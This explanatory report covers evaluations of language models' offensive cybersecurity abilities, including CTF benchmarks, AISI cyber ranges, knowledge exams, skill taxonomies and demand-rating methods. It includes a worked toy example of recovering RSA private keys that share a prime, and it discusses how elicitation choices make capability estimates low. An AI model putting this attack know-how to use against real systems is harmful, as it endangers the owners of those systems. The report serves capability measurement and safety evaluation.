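# Security Knowledge and General Competence in Evaluations of Language Models for Cybersecurity

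## What does a language model need in order to carry out a cyberattack?

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces text and computer code in response to instructions. When connected to a computer, it can look for flaws in other software and use them to break in, or find them early enough for the software's owners to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked these abilities since 2023.

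Carrying out a cyberattack draws on both security knowledge and general agentic competence. Security knowledge consists of facts, concepts and procedures specific to the field, such as the known classes of flaw, the techniques that exploit them and the use of security tools. General agentic competence consists of abilities useful in many fields: reasoning, coding, mathematics, tool use, planning, and recovering from errors over many steps. Researchers disagree about how to separate the two, and about which accounts for the rapid rise in models' ability to attack computer networks. The second disagreement has practical consequences for the people who build, regulate and buy these systems.

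### The agent and its target

A model that only answers questions can explain an attack but cannot carry one out. To do that, it has to run as an agent that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 40 hacking tasks, divides each turn of this loop into three parts. First, the agent uses the contents of its memory to write a response containing a command. The environment then executes the command and returns an observation, such as the contents of a file. Finally, the agent updates its memory with the response and the observation. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns.

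The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software that runs the loop. It supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions, and its design affects the outcome. The Cybench scaffold kept only the first prompt and the last three exchanges in memory, so the agent could still see a password it had found ten steps earlier only if it kept copying the password into its notes.

A scaffold can be very simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic, the model's developer, searched open-source software for flaws. The team put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability, and let it experiment. Separate copies of the agent worked on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain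 a flaw, and a final copy checked each report. This scaffold contains little security expertise, so most of what the agent knew about flaws must have come from the model.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, and an exploit is the code or procedure that abuses it. Someone who finds a vulnerability may not be able to build an exploit for it. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes where the program should not allow it, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. A one-day (Carlini and colleagues write "N-day") is a vulnerability that has been publicly disclosed, and it remains dangerous wherever users have not installed the fix.

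### Tests and their scores

The first cyber tests for language models used multiple-choice questions, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Evaluators then borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions and later built simulations of whole operations.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, an agent receives a deliberately flawed system and has to recover a hidden string, the flag. Cybench took its tasks from four competitions and six categories, including cryptography, web security and forensics. The first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes, for the easiest, and 24 hours and 54 minutes, for the hardest. One task, MOTP, presents a login page protected by a one-time password. An agent can reach the flag by finding the user name and ordinary password in the source files and exploiting a programming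 error that lets a visitor bypass the one-time code.

CTFs usually exercise one skill in a self-contained setting. A cyber range is a simulated network, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* stresses that attacking one requires an agent to chain different capabilities over a long sequence of actions. The range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The designers of that range planted its weaknesses. The much harder range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has no planted attack path, so an agent has to discover one.

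Ranges still leave out much of what a real intruder would face. The 32-step network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) noted that Zero Energy runs automated protection on its machines but has no team, human or AI, to respond to incidents.

A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task and report the share of attempts that succeed. The first model to finish the 32-step range did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The single-attempt rate can also understate the chance that an attacker who can try repeatedly will succeed. If each attempt has a 0.3 probability of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 −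 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small budget can make a model seem less capable than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and that agents solved a further 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the budget grew from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

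Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do, and it includes the token budget, prompts, tools and number of attempts. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. AISI sometimes knowingly accepts an underestimate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what recent models can do.

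Contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in the training data, inflates scores because a model may remember an answer that it was meant to work out. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce this risk. Carlini and colleagues went further and tested on zero-days, since no training text can have described a flaw that nobody had found. A model can't remember those particular bugs, but it can still remember many similar ones, and that kind of memory is a large part of security knowledge.

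A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

### A worked example: two keys with a common prime

RSA is a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains a modulus, a number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who learns the primes can compute the private key and impersonate its owner. The method is safe because nobody knows a practical way to factor a modulus of several hundred digits.

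Suppose that an agent receives two files holding toy public keys, with moduli 10403 and 10807, and has to recover the private keys.

The agent first needs to know that two keys sometimes share a prime, and that both can then be broken. Nothing in the two numbers suggests this. In theory it should never happen, because there are around 10¹⁵⁰ primes of the size that a 1024-bit key uses, but some devices generate their keys before they have gathered enough randomness. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) surveyed servers across the Internet and obtained the private keys of 0.50% of the hosts that used TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, because their public keys had factors in common. Most of the vulnerable hosts appeared to be embedded devices or machines without a screen and keyboard. An agent that doesn't know keys can share primes will probably try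 to factor each modulus separately, which works on five-digit numbers but is hopeless on real ones.

The next step is mathematics. If two moduli share a prime, that prime is their greatest common divisor, and Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division. Dividing 10807 by 10403 leaves 404, dividing 10403 by 404 leaves 303, dividing 404 by 303 leaves 101, and 101 divides 303 exactly. The shared prime is therefore 101, and the other two primes are 10403 ÷ 101 = 103 and 10807 ÷ 101 = 107. These primes determine the private keys. If the first key's public exponent is 7, its private exponent is 8743, because 7 × 8743 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100 × 102 = 10200.

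The shortcut saves a great deal of time on full-size moduli. Heninger (2017) reported that computing a greatest common divisor for 1024-bit moduli took 15 microseconds, whereas researchers had needed two and a half years to factor a 768-bit modulus.

An agent that knows the weakness and the arithmetic also needs coding ability to search a large collection of keys. A collection of 75 million keys contains about 2.8 quadrillion pairs, and at 15 microseconds a pair, a simple loop on one processor would run for more than 1,300 years. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, a study by the security vendor Keyfactor, analysed a collection of that size, together with 100 million certificates from public logs, on a single rented virtual machine. It used an algorithm designed for that scale and found at least 435,000 vulnerable certificates, 1 in 172 of those that Keyfactor had found on the Internet.

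The whole attempt depends on tool use. The agent has to open the files, extract the moduli from their encoding, run the script, notice if it crashes, and submit the result in the required format.

| Ability | What happens if the agent lacks it | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge | It never compares the keys and tries to factor each one alone | 0 |
| Mathematics | It suspects a shared prime but cannot extract it | 0 |
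| Coding | Its program is wrong, or too slow for the full collection | 0 |
| Tool use | It misreads the files, or never gets the script to run | 0 |

Cybench gives a score of 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else, so repeating the task does not reveal which step a model fails at. A model that recalls the weakness in one attempt out of ten, and does everything else perfectly, scores 10%. So does a model that always recalls the weakness but writes a working program only one time in ten. Training in security might greatly improve the first model's score but would not help the second.

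Zhang and colleagues narrowed the search by adding subtasks, which are intermediate questions that earn partial credit. But these questions can also help the agent. In MOTP, one subtask asks which file contains the flaw in the one-time password check, and the next subtask names that file. In the run that Zhang and colleagues print, the agent got the first of these questions wrong but still captured the flag. Someone who read the agent's full log could learn more than either kind of score shows, but that would take more work.

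### Who needs the division

Developers of general models face this question at every upgrade. Suppose a company trains a new model to write better code and work longer without supervision, and adds nothing about security. If cyber skill follows from general competence, the company has unintentionally made a more dangerous model and should test it as one. The company can limit cyber skill by controlling the training data if that skill depends on security material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that took both precautions. It removed collections of exploits, malware source code and operational attack methods from the training data, then tested the model on 40 of Irregular's challenges that isolate single skills and 10 that require a long operation. Removing the material helps much less if a lack of security knowledge was not what limited the model.

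Regulators want warning before a capability spreads. AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to inform how governments prepare. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records its joint work with its American counterpart, CAISI. The benchmark shown in that assessment measures whether the model can develop a complete exploit for a vulnerability it is given, so it doesn't test whether the model can find vulnerabilities. Tests like this take time and specialist staff. If ordinary scores in coding and mathematics predicted cyber performance, regulators could get a warning from figures that developers already publish.

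The answer matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, cites AISI reporting that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months. If added security training makes a large difference, someone may later make an open-weight model more capable than it was when tested on its release day.

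Public benchmark scores are a poor guide for a corporate security team choosing between the strongest general model and a weaker model trained in security. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, that his firm's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through a combination of additional training and human expertise. Slater sells such agents, and his account does not separate the effect of the training from that of the experts. A buyer would need to know the effect of each to judge whether the gain would last if the model were changed.

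### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that cyber skill follows from general competence. Carlini and colleagues state it most clearly, writing that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security capabilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." This claim concerns only deliberate training, and a model can learn a great deal about security from ordinary text and code without anyone planning it. The claim is also a developer's account of its own model, and it cannot show how the model would have performed if security material had been removed from its training data.

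The second hypothesis is that cyber skill requires dedicated security training. *MiST* (2026) is based on the view that general-purpose training may not meet the needs of security work, partly because good security text is scarce. It adds a stage of training on security material between a model's basic training and its final adjustment. *CyberFactory* (2026) turns records of disclosed vulnerabilities into tasks whose solutions a computer can check, and trains an open-weight model, OpenAegis, on a teacher model's successful attempts. The teacher was given written guidance on how to proceed. OpenAegis moved towards the same way of working without seeing that guidance, which suggests that the training taught it a procedure as well as improving its results. Such gains in an open-weight model do not show whether a stronger general model would need the same training.

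If general competence matters most, two models with equal scores in coding, mathematics and long tasks should perform about equally in a cyber range regardless of their security training, and removing security material from the training data should barely affect their performance. If security training matters most, a model that received it should outperform one with equal general scores that didn't, and a model trained without security material should do worse even if its general scores hold steady. The answer may also differ by task. A CTF challenge may depend on one obscure fact about RSA keys, while a 32-step intrusion requires the agent to keep track of its progress for hours.

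## Where does security knowledge end and general competence begin?

The two hypotheses make different predictions only if someone can say which abilities belong to security. Irregular has tried to list these abilities in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* (2024, revised April 2025), a taxonomy of the skills an attacker needs. It deliberately leaves out coding and planning.

### Irregular's taxonomy

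Irregular separates capabilities from domains. A capability is the ability to apply security knowledge and know-how to reach a goal, and a domain is the setting in which the attacker applies it. Reconnaissance, for instance, is a capability. Before an attack, it may mean collecting public information about a company's staff and internet-facing machines. After a break-in, it means working out the layout of the internal network from configuration files and recorded traffic.

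The taxonomy lists five main capabilities: reconnaissance, writing attack tools and malware, using existing tools, staying hidden, and gaining access, which includes both exploiting software and deceiving people. The 2025 revision added recognising a known vulnerability in a target as a sub-capability of gaining access. Its domains include mobile devices and industrial control systems. A short separate list covers "strengths", which are rare advantages such as being able to break common encryption.

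*AgentOmnia* (2026), a framework for training general agents, uses the words "capability" and "domain" differently. There, a capability is something like planning or tool use that stays the same across domains. By that usage, security as a whole would be one domain among many, and most of Irregular's capabilities would be mixtures of general abilities applied to security.

Irregular leaves out planning and agentic reasoning because they are not unique to cybersecurity, though it acknowledges that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. It also accepts that coding skill probably correlates highly with cyber skill, but it leaves out such correlated skills, arguing that they have no clear boundary, that security tests already exercise them, and that the industry already gives them enough attention.

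The boundary argument is that if coding counts as part of cyber skill, one could argue that proficiency in English does too, and the list would never end. But a tester can limit the list to abilities that differ between the models under test. If all of them read English well, proficiency in English can't explain the differences in their scores, whereas coding ability might explain a lot. Irregular also draws a boundary itself. It acknowledges in a footnote that malware development overlaps significantly with general coding, but keeps it in the taxonomy because, in the company's experience, it is distinct enough to evaluate separately. That is a judgement of degree, and someone else could make the same judgement about other kinds of code that attackers write.

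Security tests also exercise coding. In Irregular's example, an agent receives a long network recording, traffic logs and configuration files, and has to write a program to parse them. An agent that can't write the program gets a low score for a security capability. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a time when models routinely failed at tasks such as finding exploitable input-checking flaws in web applications. It says those models struggled with basic logic, had limited coding ability and lacked depth in reasoning. If these weaknesses caused the failures, as the paper implies, then the models did poorly on abilities in the taxonomy because they were weak in abilities outside it.

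The claim that coding already gets enough attention is a reasonable basis for dividing work among evaluations, but it is less helpful for explaining a cyber score. A coding score from another test, with a different scaffold and token budget, can't simply be subtracted from the cyber score. The argument also wouldn't work for planning during an attack. Irregular later built the benchmark *CyScenarioBench* on the grounds that isolated tasks miss the complexity, uncertainty and dependency structure of real campaigns, which are the conditions where an agent most needs to plan.

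So the omissions make sense for a company deciding which security tests to build, but the resulting scores still measure more than security skill.

### Facts, concepts, procedures and skills

Irregular says it measures practical skill rather than knowledge, but the line between the two is also uncertain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, count practical skill as a kind of knowledge. To build CSEBenchmark, a multiple-choice test, they broke three online guides to becoming a security professional into 345 points of knowledge. Two practitioners labelled each point by the kind of mastery it requires, and a more experienced expert settled their disagreements.

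The result was 121 factual points, 136 conceptual points and 88 procedural points. Factual knowledge only needs memorising, such as the status codes a web server uses to report success or failure. Conceptual knowledge requires understanding principles, such as how the SSL protocol protects a connection. Procedural knowledge requires practice, such as using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

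Irregular and Wang and colleagues classify nearly identical abilities differently. Irregular lists the use of hashcat, a password-cracking program, as a capability, while Wang and colleagues list the use of John the Ripper, a similar program, as procedural knowledge. Their label fits what a multiple-choice test can measure, since a model can pick the right next step from four options without running the program and responding to its output.

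Much of CSEBenchmark also has little to do with security. The heading "Security Skills and Knowledge" covers 175 of the 345 knowledge points but only 3,759 of the 11,050 questions. Programming and web technologies, including Python and the database language SQL, account for 12 knowledge points but 4,738 questions, because longer source material produced more questions. A model could answer a large part of the test using ordinary computing knowledge.

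The US government's framework for describing cybersecurity jobs separates knowledge from skill more strictly. *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) defines knowledge as "a retrievable set of concepts within memory" and skill as "the capacity to perform an observable action." Its examples include knowledge of threats and vulnerabilities, and skill in recognising the alerts of an intrusion detection system. Knowledge and skill statements describe the worker, while separate task statements describe the work. One piece of knowledge may apply to many tasks, and a task may require several pieces of knowledge and several skills.

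The 2017 edition of the framework also had statements about abilities. The 2020 revision merged these into skills, which NIST (2022), the US standards agency that publishes the framework, counts among the revision's most significant changes. The change suits the evaluation of language models, because a tester can observe what a model does but can only infer what it has in memory from its answers.

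NICE, however, does not separate security from other fields. The statements Petersen and colleagues use to illustrate data analysis include knowledge of data mining and skill in developing algorithms, which a marketing department would also want. Like Wang and colleagues, they list everything a security worker needs, whereas Irregular lists only what is specific to security work. A score based on the longer list will count general competence as security knowledge. The shorter list omits general competence, which still affects the score.

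### Three criteria and four hard cases

A tester could call an ability security-specific based on its content, if nobody can describe it without mentioning attackers, vulnerabilities, defences or tools made for them. This criterion is the easiest to apply because the tester only has to read the test question.

A stricter criterion is transfer, which classes an ability as security-specific if improving it would not improve performance in other fields. Irregular relies on a version of this criterion when it excludes planning. Abilities meet the criterion to varying degrees, and the result depends on which other fields one thinks to check.

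Under the third criterion, withholding, an ability is security-specific if it disappears when a model's training leaves out security material. This is a causal test, so applying it properly requires a training experiment. It also depends on the content criterion, because somebody has to decide which documents count as security material before removing them.

The three criteria agree on easy cases, such as arithmetic, but often disagree on abilities that matter in real attacks.

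**Reading disassembled code.** An attacker often has a program's machine code but not its source. A disassembler turns the machine code into a list of processor instructions, and the reader has to work out what they do together. This ability is general by content, because the task itself doesn't involve security, and by transfer, because it also helps with fixing compilers and making programs run faster. The withholding test might give a different result. Much of the writing that explains disassembled programs in plain language probably consists of malware reports and reverse-engineering tutorials, which a developer who filtered out security material broadly would remove. Wang and colleagues include introductory reverse engineering in their list of what a security expert should know.

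**Lattice mathematics in cryptanalysis.** A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. People who break encryption use short vectors in a lattice to recover a secret key from partial information about it. For example, if the starting vectors are (7, 3) and (9, 4), subtracting the first from the second gives (2, 1), and subtracting three times (2, 1) from (7, 3) gives the shorter vector (1, 0). Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions but very hard in several hundred.

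The mathematics is general by all three criteria. The best-known algorithm for the problem first appeared in 1982 as part of a method for factoring polynomials, and it would still appear in the mathematics texts used to train a model if the developer removed everything about security. Recognising that a leaking key can be turned into a short-vector problem has security content. That idea might well disappear with the security texts, although a model strong enough in mathematics could rediscover it. In the RSA example, Euclid's algorithm is likewise general, while the idea of comparing two keys has security content.

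**Knowing a password-cracking tool's options.** Systems usually store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, and a cracking tool scrambles guesses until one matches. Knowing which option selects which kind of hash is security-specific by content and has little use elsewhere. It would probably disappear under withholding too. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are weak on specialised tools because training text rarely covers them, though they did not test this by changing the training. But the tool's manual is often available on the test machine, and an agent that can follow documentation can make up for the missing knowledge by reading a few hundred tokens. The most clearly security-specific ability of the four may therefore have the least effect on an agent's score.

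Many attacks start with a suspicion that a program trusts an input, such as a file name or a stated length, without checking it. Under the content criterion, whether this suspicion counts as security knowledge depends on how it is described. Looking for "a flaw that an attacker could abuse" sounds like security, while looking for "a case that the programmer forgot" sounds like ordinary software testing. The habit does transfer to testing and code review. A model would probably still learn it if security material were withheld, because ordinary code is full of input checks and corrections that add missing ones. But the model might not learn how much an attacker can gain from one missing check.

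| Ability | By content | By transfer | By withholding (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading disassembled code | General | General | Partly security-specific |
| Finding short vectors in a lattice | General | General | General |
| Recognising that a leaking key gives a short-vector problem | Security-specific | Mostly security-specific | Security-specific, unless the model rediscovers it |
| Knowing a cracking tool's options | Security-specific | Security-specific | Security-specific, unless the manual is available |
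| Suspecting an unchecked input | Depends on wording | General | Mostly general |

Which criterion to use depends on the decision. A developer choosing what to filter from the training data needs the withholding criterion, and a regulator forecasting cyber skill from general scores needs the transfer criterion. An exam writer needs only the content criterion. Errors arise when evaluators label abilities by one criterion and draw conclusions that need another. For example, if a model gets better at reverse-engineering puzzles after training on ordinary code, a tester who classifies those puzzles as security might report a gain in security knowledge when the model has only become better at reading code.

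### Rating demands instead of sorting tasks

These criteria sort abilities into two groups, but most security tasks need abilities from both. A tester can instead rate how much of each ability a task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning and comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each level of each scale has a written description and three example questions.

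GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check that the scales made sense to people, Zhou and colleagues had five human raters score a sample and reach a consensus. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and that consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

The same scales then describe models. Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve to it:

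P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the demand, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, meaning the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues based that estimate on only the 3,785 questions where no other demand was higher than the demand for this knowledge, to keep other difficulties from affecting it.

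Suppose that raters scored the shared-prime task 4 for security knowledge, 2 for mathematics and 3 for coding. A model with abilities of 2, 4 and 4 on those scales should usually fail, and comparing its abilities with the task's scores suggests that the reason is too little security knowledge. A model with abilities of 4, 4 and 2 should also usually fail, because its coding is too weak.

Demand ratings also predict results fairly well. The ADeLe Team trained a predictor on the ratings and tested it on types of task it had not seen. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one it got wrong, the predictor rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison of profiles in the shared-prime example is simpler and would probably predict less accurately.

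ADeLe can't yet separate security knowledge from general competence, because it has no security scale. Its scale for knowledge of the formal sciences covers computer science along with mathematics and logic, and its scale for applied sciences explicitly excludes information technology. Security knowledge and mathematical knowledge would therefore add to the same rating, when a tester wants to separate them. ADeLe also has no separate scale for tool use. *Nature* published the paper in 2026, but the scales remain at version 1.0, and the ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help define newer versions now that models and agents are much more capable.

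The nearest equivalent for security tasks is CLASP, from Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*. It has one set of five-level scales for security functions, such as reconnaissance, exploitation and patching, and another for planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, perception and reflection. Khurana and Jain applied the scales to 21 published works and report high agreement between raters, at about 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, though they call these figures provisional.

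They also propose comparing the level of each agentic ability a task requires with the level the agent has. An agent with level 2 planning scores 2/3 for planning on a task that requires level 3. An agent with a higher level than the task requires also loses points, on the grounds that it wastes effort. The score is useful for judging how well an agent's design suits its job, but this penalty would mislead anyone who read the score as a measure of ability.

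CLASP has scales for agents, which ADeLe lacks, but it does not have ADeLe's scales for knowledge. Its security scales record how far an attack got. Exploitation, for example, runs from noting a plausible vulnerability (level 1) to gaining control of the underlying system (level 5). An agent could reach level 5 by knowing an obscure fact or through hours of trial and error. Khurana and Jain cite an experiment in which giving an agent the public description of a vulnerability raised its success rate from 7% to 87%. They treat this as evidence about perception, the ability to discover information in the environment. It could equally be evidence about security knowledge, since the description contained information about the flaw that the agent might otherwise have had to know.

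Anyone who combined them would have to decide whether to rate the model alone or with its scaffold. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies demand ratings to office work and warns that its profiles describe models in isolation, while a real agent's memory, planning modules and tools compensate for some of the model's limits. The Cybench agent that had to keep copying a password into its notes would have faced a lower demand for memory if its scaffold had stored the password.

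A security scale would also need a written description of what counts as security knowledge, and whoever wrote it would face the same dispute over the boundary. Ratings do at least let a task score high on two scales at once, but they can separate the effects of two abilities only if some tasks demand much of one and little of the other. In ADeLe, most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations, and only two pairs exceeded 0.8. The correlations could be higher in a set of realistic attacks, because the hard ones tend to require obscure knowledge, careful coding and long planning together. Its designers would have to add some tasks that depend on a rare fact but need almost no code, and others that need a lot of code but no security knowledge beyond what the instructions supply.

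## How much do models know about security, and does knowing predict doing?

Written exams measure security knowledge more directly than any hacking test, because a model doesn't have to open files, run programs or keep track of a plan for hours. Many exam questions do also take some reasoning. Language models do well in these exams. Several research teams have compared models' exam scores with their hacking scores and concluded that models know much more than they can do.

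### How the exams are made

Older exams draw on textbooks, technical documents and industry guides. SecEval (2023) has 2,126 questions from such sources, and CyberMetric (2024) has 10,000. WMDP (2024) covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with the cybersecurity questions grouped as WMDP-cyber. It is meant to serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge and to test methods for making a model forget that knowledge.

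Newer exams use material closer to real security work. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) uses practice questions for professional certificates, collected from public websites. Another exam, CTFKnow, uses write-ups that competitors publish to explain how they solved CTF tasks.

Language models often write the questions for these tests, and some of the questions are faulty. For CSEBenchmark, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo source material on each point of knowledge and had it write questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. After they removed duplicates, people with security expertise answered the remaining 11,468 questions without seeing the source material. This check revealed faults in 1,726 questions (15%). In 831 of these, the answer key was wrong or the options included no right answer or more than one, so even a model that knew the material would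 have lost marks. After corrections and deletions, 11,050 questions remained.

Free answers need a marker, usually another language model. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a candidate can guess. Suppose that a model knows a fraction p of the answers and picks evenly among k options on the rest. Its expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the usual correction for guessing:

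p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all four options. If it can always rule out two wrong options, it guesses right half the time when it doesn't know the answer, and a score of 70% means it knows only 40% of the answers.

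Wang and colleagues limited the effect of guessing by moving the right answer through positions A, B, C and D, running each question five times, and giving credit only if the model was right every time. The correction formula doesn't apply to these scores. The rule also penalizes a model that usually knows the answer. If a model has a 95% chance of being right in each of the four arrangements, independently, it gets credit for only 81% of the questions, and the repeats can lower that further.

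### What models know

GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models that Wang and colleagues tested, at 85.42%, followed by the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 at 84.92%. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both factual and conceptual questions but 82% on procedural ones.

Models were weakest on specialised tools and uncommon commands, and did much better on commands that every system administrator uses. On 29 of the 345 points, no model reached 80%, and 24 of those were procedural. They included Wireshark, the exploitation framework Metasploit and several forensic tools.

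DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason at length before answering, scored only 80.62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning can't make up for imprecise recall and may distort it. But they reported the other models' best scores from three prompting methods and used only one method for R1, which may explain part of the difference.

CyberCertBench separates general from specialised knowledge more sharply. Its 437 questions come from four kinds of certificate, and Keppler and colleagues take 80% as the typical pass mark for a human professional. Leading models passed on Cisco's questions about general networking and security. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on questions about the industrial security standard ISA/IEC 62443, with 81%. No model passed on questions about configuring products from the security vendor Fortinet, where the best score was 62.4%.

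Models know widely discussed ideas about both office and industrial systems, and many of the top models did pass on general concepts of industrial security. Their main weakness is the wording of formal standards and the details of one company's products. Keppler and colleagues think this is probably because web text contains little of this material. On the hardest questions about the industrial standard, larger models did hardly better than smaller ones, which fits that explanation.

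The industrial results come from few questions, only 53 of them on the standard. With so few, a score of 81% has a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 89%, and the one model that passed may not know more than some that failed. The questions and their answers had also been on public websites, so models may have trained on them, which makes the low scores more believable than the high ones.

### CTFKnow: recognising an answer and producing one

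In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask why models fail at CTF tasks. A CTF score combines technical knowledge with reasoning, so they built CTFKnow to measure the knowledge separately.

The researchers started with more than 10,000 write-ups from over 700 competitions held in the previous five years. They kept the 1,084 that were long enough, described the task and didn't depend on images. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of knowledge from each, recording the situation, the method of attack and an example. DeepSeek, a model from a different developer, discarded any that didn't match the write-up. GPT-4 then turned the rest into multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek filtered those too, which left 1,996. Removing the options and adjusting the wording produced a free-answer version of each. Two of the researchers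 checked a sample of 323 questions and found slight errors in two.

One question describes a server on which an attacker can run commands but sees only whether each one succeeded or failed. The candidate has to say which command would reveal whether the current folder contains files whose names begin with "f". The multiple-choice version offers four commands to choose from, while the free-answer version requires the candidate to come up with the command.

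The table gives the scores, with the correction for guessing added.

| Candidate | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 83.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3-70b | 86.5% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.9% | 81.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.2% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79.2% | 72.2% | 30.4% |
| Five undergraduate CTF players | 63.3% | 51.1% | 32.7% |

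Ji and colleagues conclude that models have most of the knowledge but are poor at matching it to a situation. The models failed more often on hard tasks. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the free-answer questions based on the easiest CTF tasks and about 45% of those based on the hardest.

Another explanation is that producing an answer takes more knowledge than recognising one. The students also scored lower without the options, keeping 64% of their corrected score. GPT-4-Turbo kept the same share and GPT-4o slightly less, so the drop for those two models may reflect only the harder format. Llama-3-70b, however, was one point behind GPT-4o in multiple choice and 14 points behind in free answers, which suggests that the multiple-choice version hid a real difference between them.

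Strict marking also lowered the free-answer scores. The marker, GPT-4-Turbo, accepted an answer only if, used unchanged, it would have the same effect as the reference answer. The choice of marker mattered less than this rule. GPT-4-Turbo's answers scored 51.9% when it marked them itself and 55.3% when Qwen, a model from another developer, marked them.

### What CTFAgent gained

Even these free-answer scores were higher than the share of real CTF tasks that models had solved in earlier studies. Ji and colleagues read the logs of those studies and found that some agents couldn't install a software library they needed, while others wrote a complete program but couldn't debug it. In one RSA task, an agent correctly identified that it had to factor the modulus, but it kept trying factoring algorithms until its time ran out and never consulted the public databases of known factors.

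They then built CTFAgent, a scaffold with two additions. The first is a retrieval system that searches knowledge taken from the write-ups and gives the model relevant pieces when it reads a task's code and again when it proposes an attack. The second is a better working environment that lets the model exchange messages with a server line by line, gives hints about common mistakes with tools, and includes a stronger decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable source code.

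With a scaffold called CTFAgent, GPT-4-Turbo solved 73 of the 100 tasks in the InterCode-CTF benchmark, up from 39. On the harder NYU CTF benchmark, it solved 18 of 200 tasks, up from 8. In picoCTF 2024, a competition for humans with nearly 7,000 teams, CTFAgent finished in the top 23.6%, while an earlier scaffold finished in the top 47.2%.

For InterCode-CTF, Ji and colleagues also recorded whether the agent identified the right flaw, even if it never captured the flag. The last column of the table shows the number of tasks solved divided by the number in which the agent identified the right flaw.

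| Scaffold | Right flaw identified | Flag captured | Captured, as a share of identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF baseline | 48 | 39 | 81% |
| CTFAgent | 82 | 73 | 89% |
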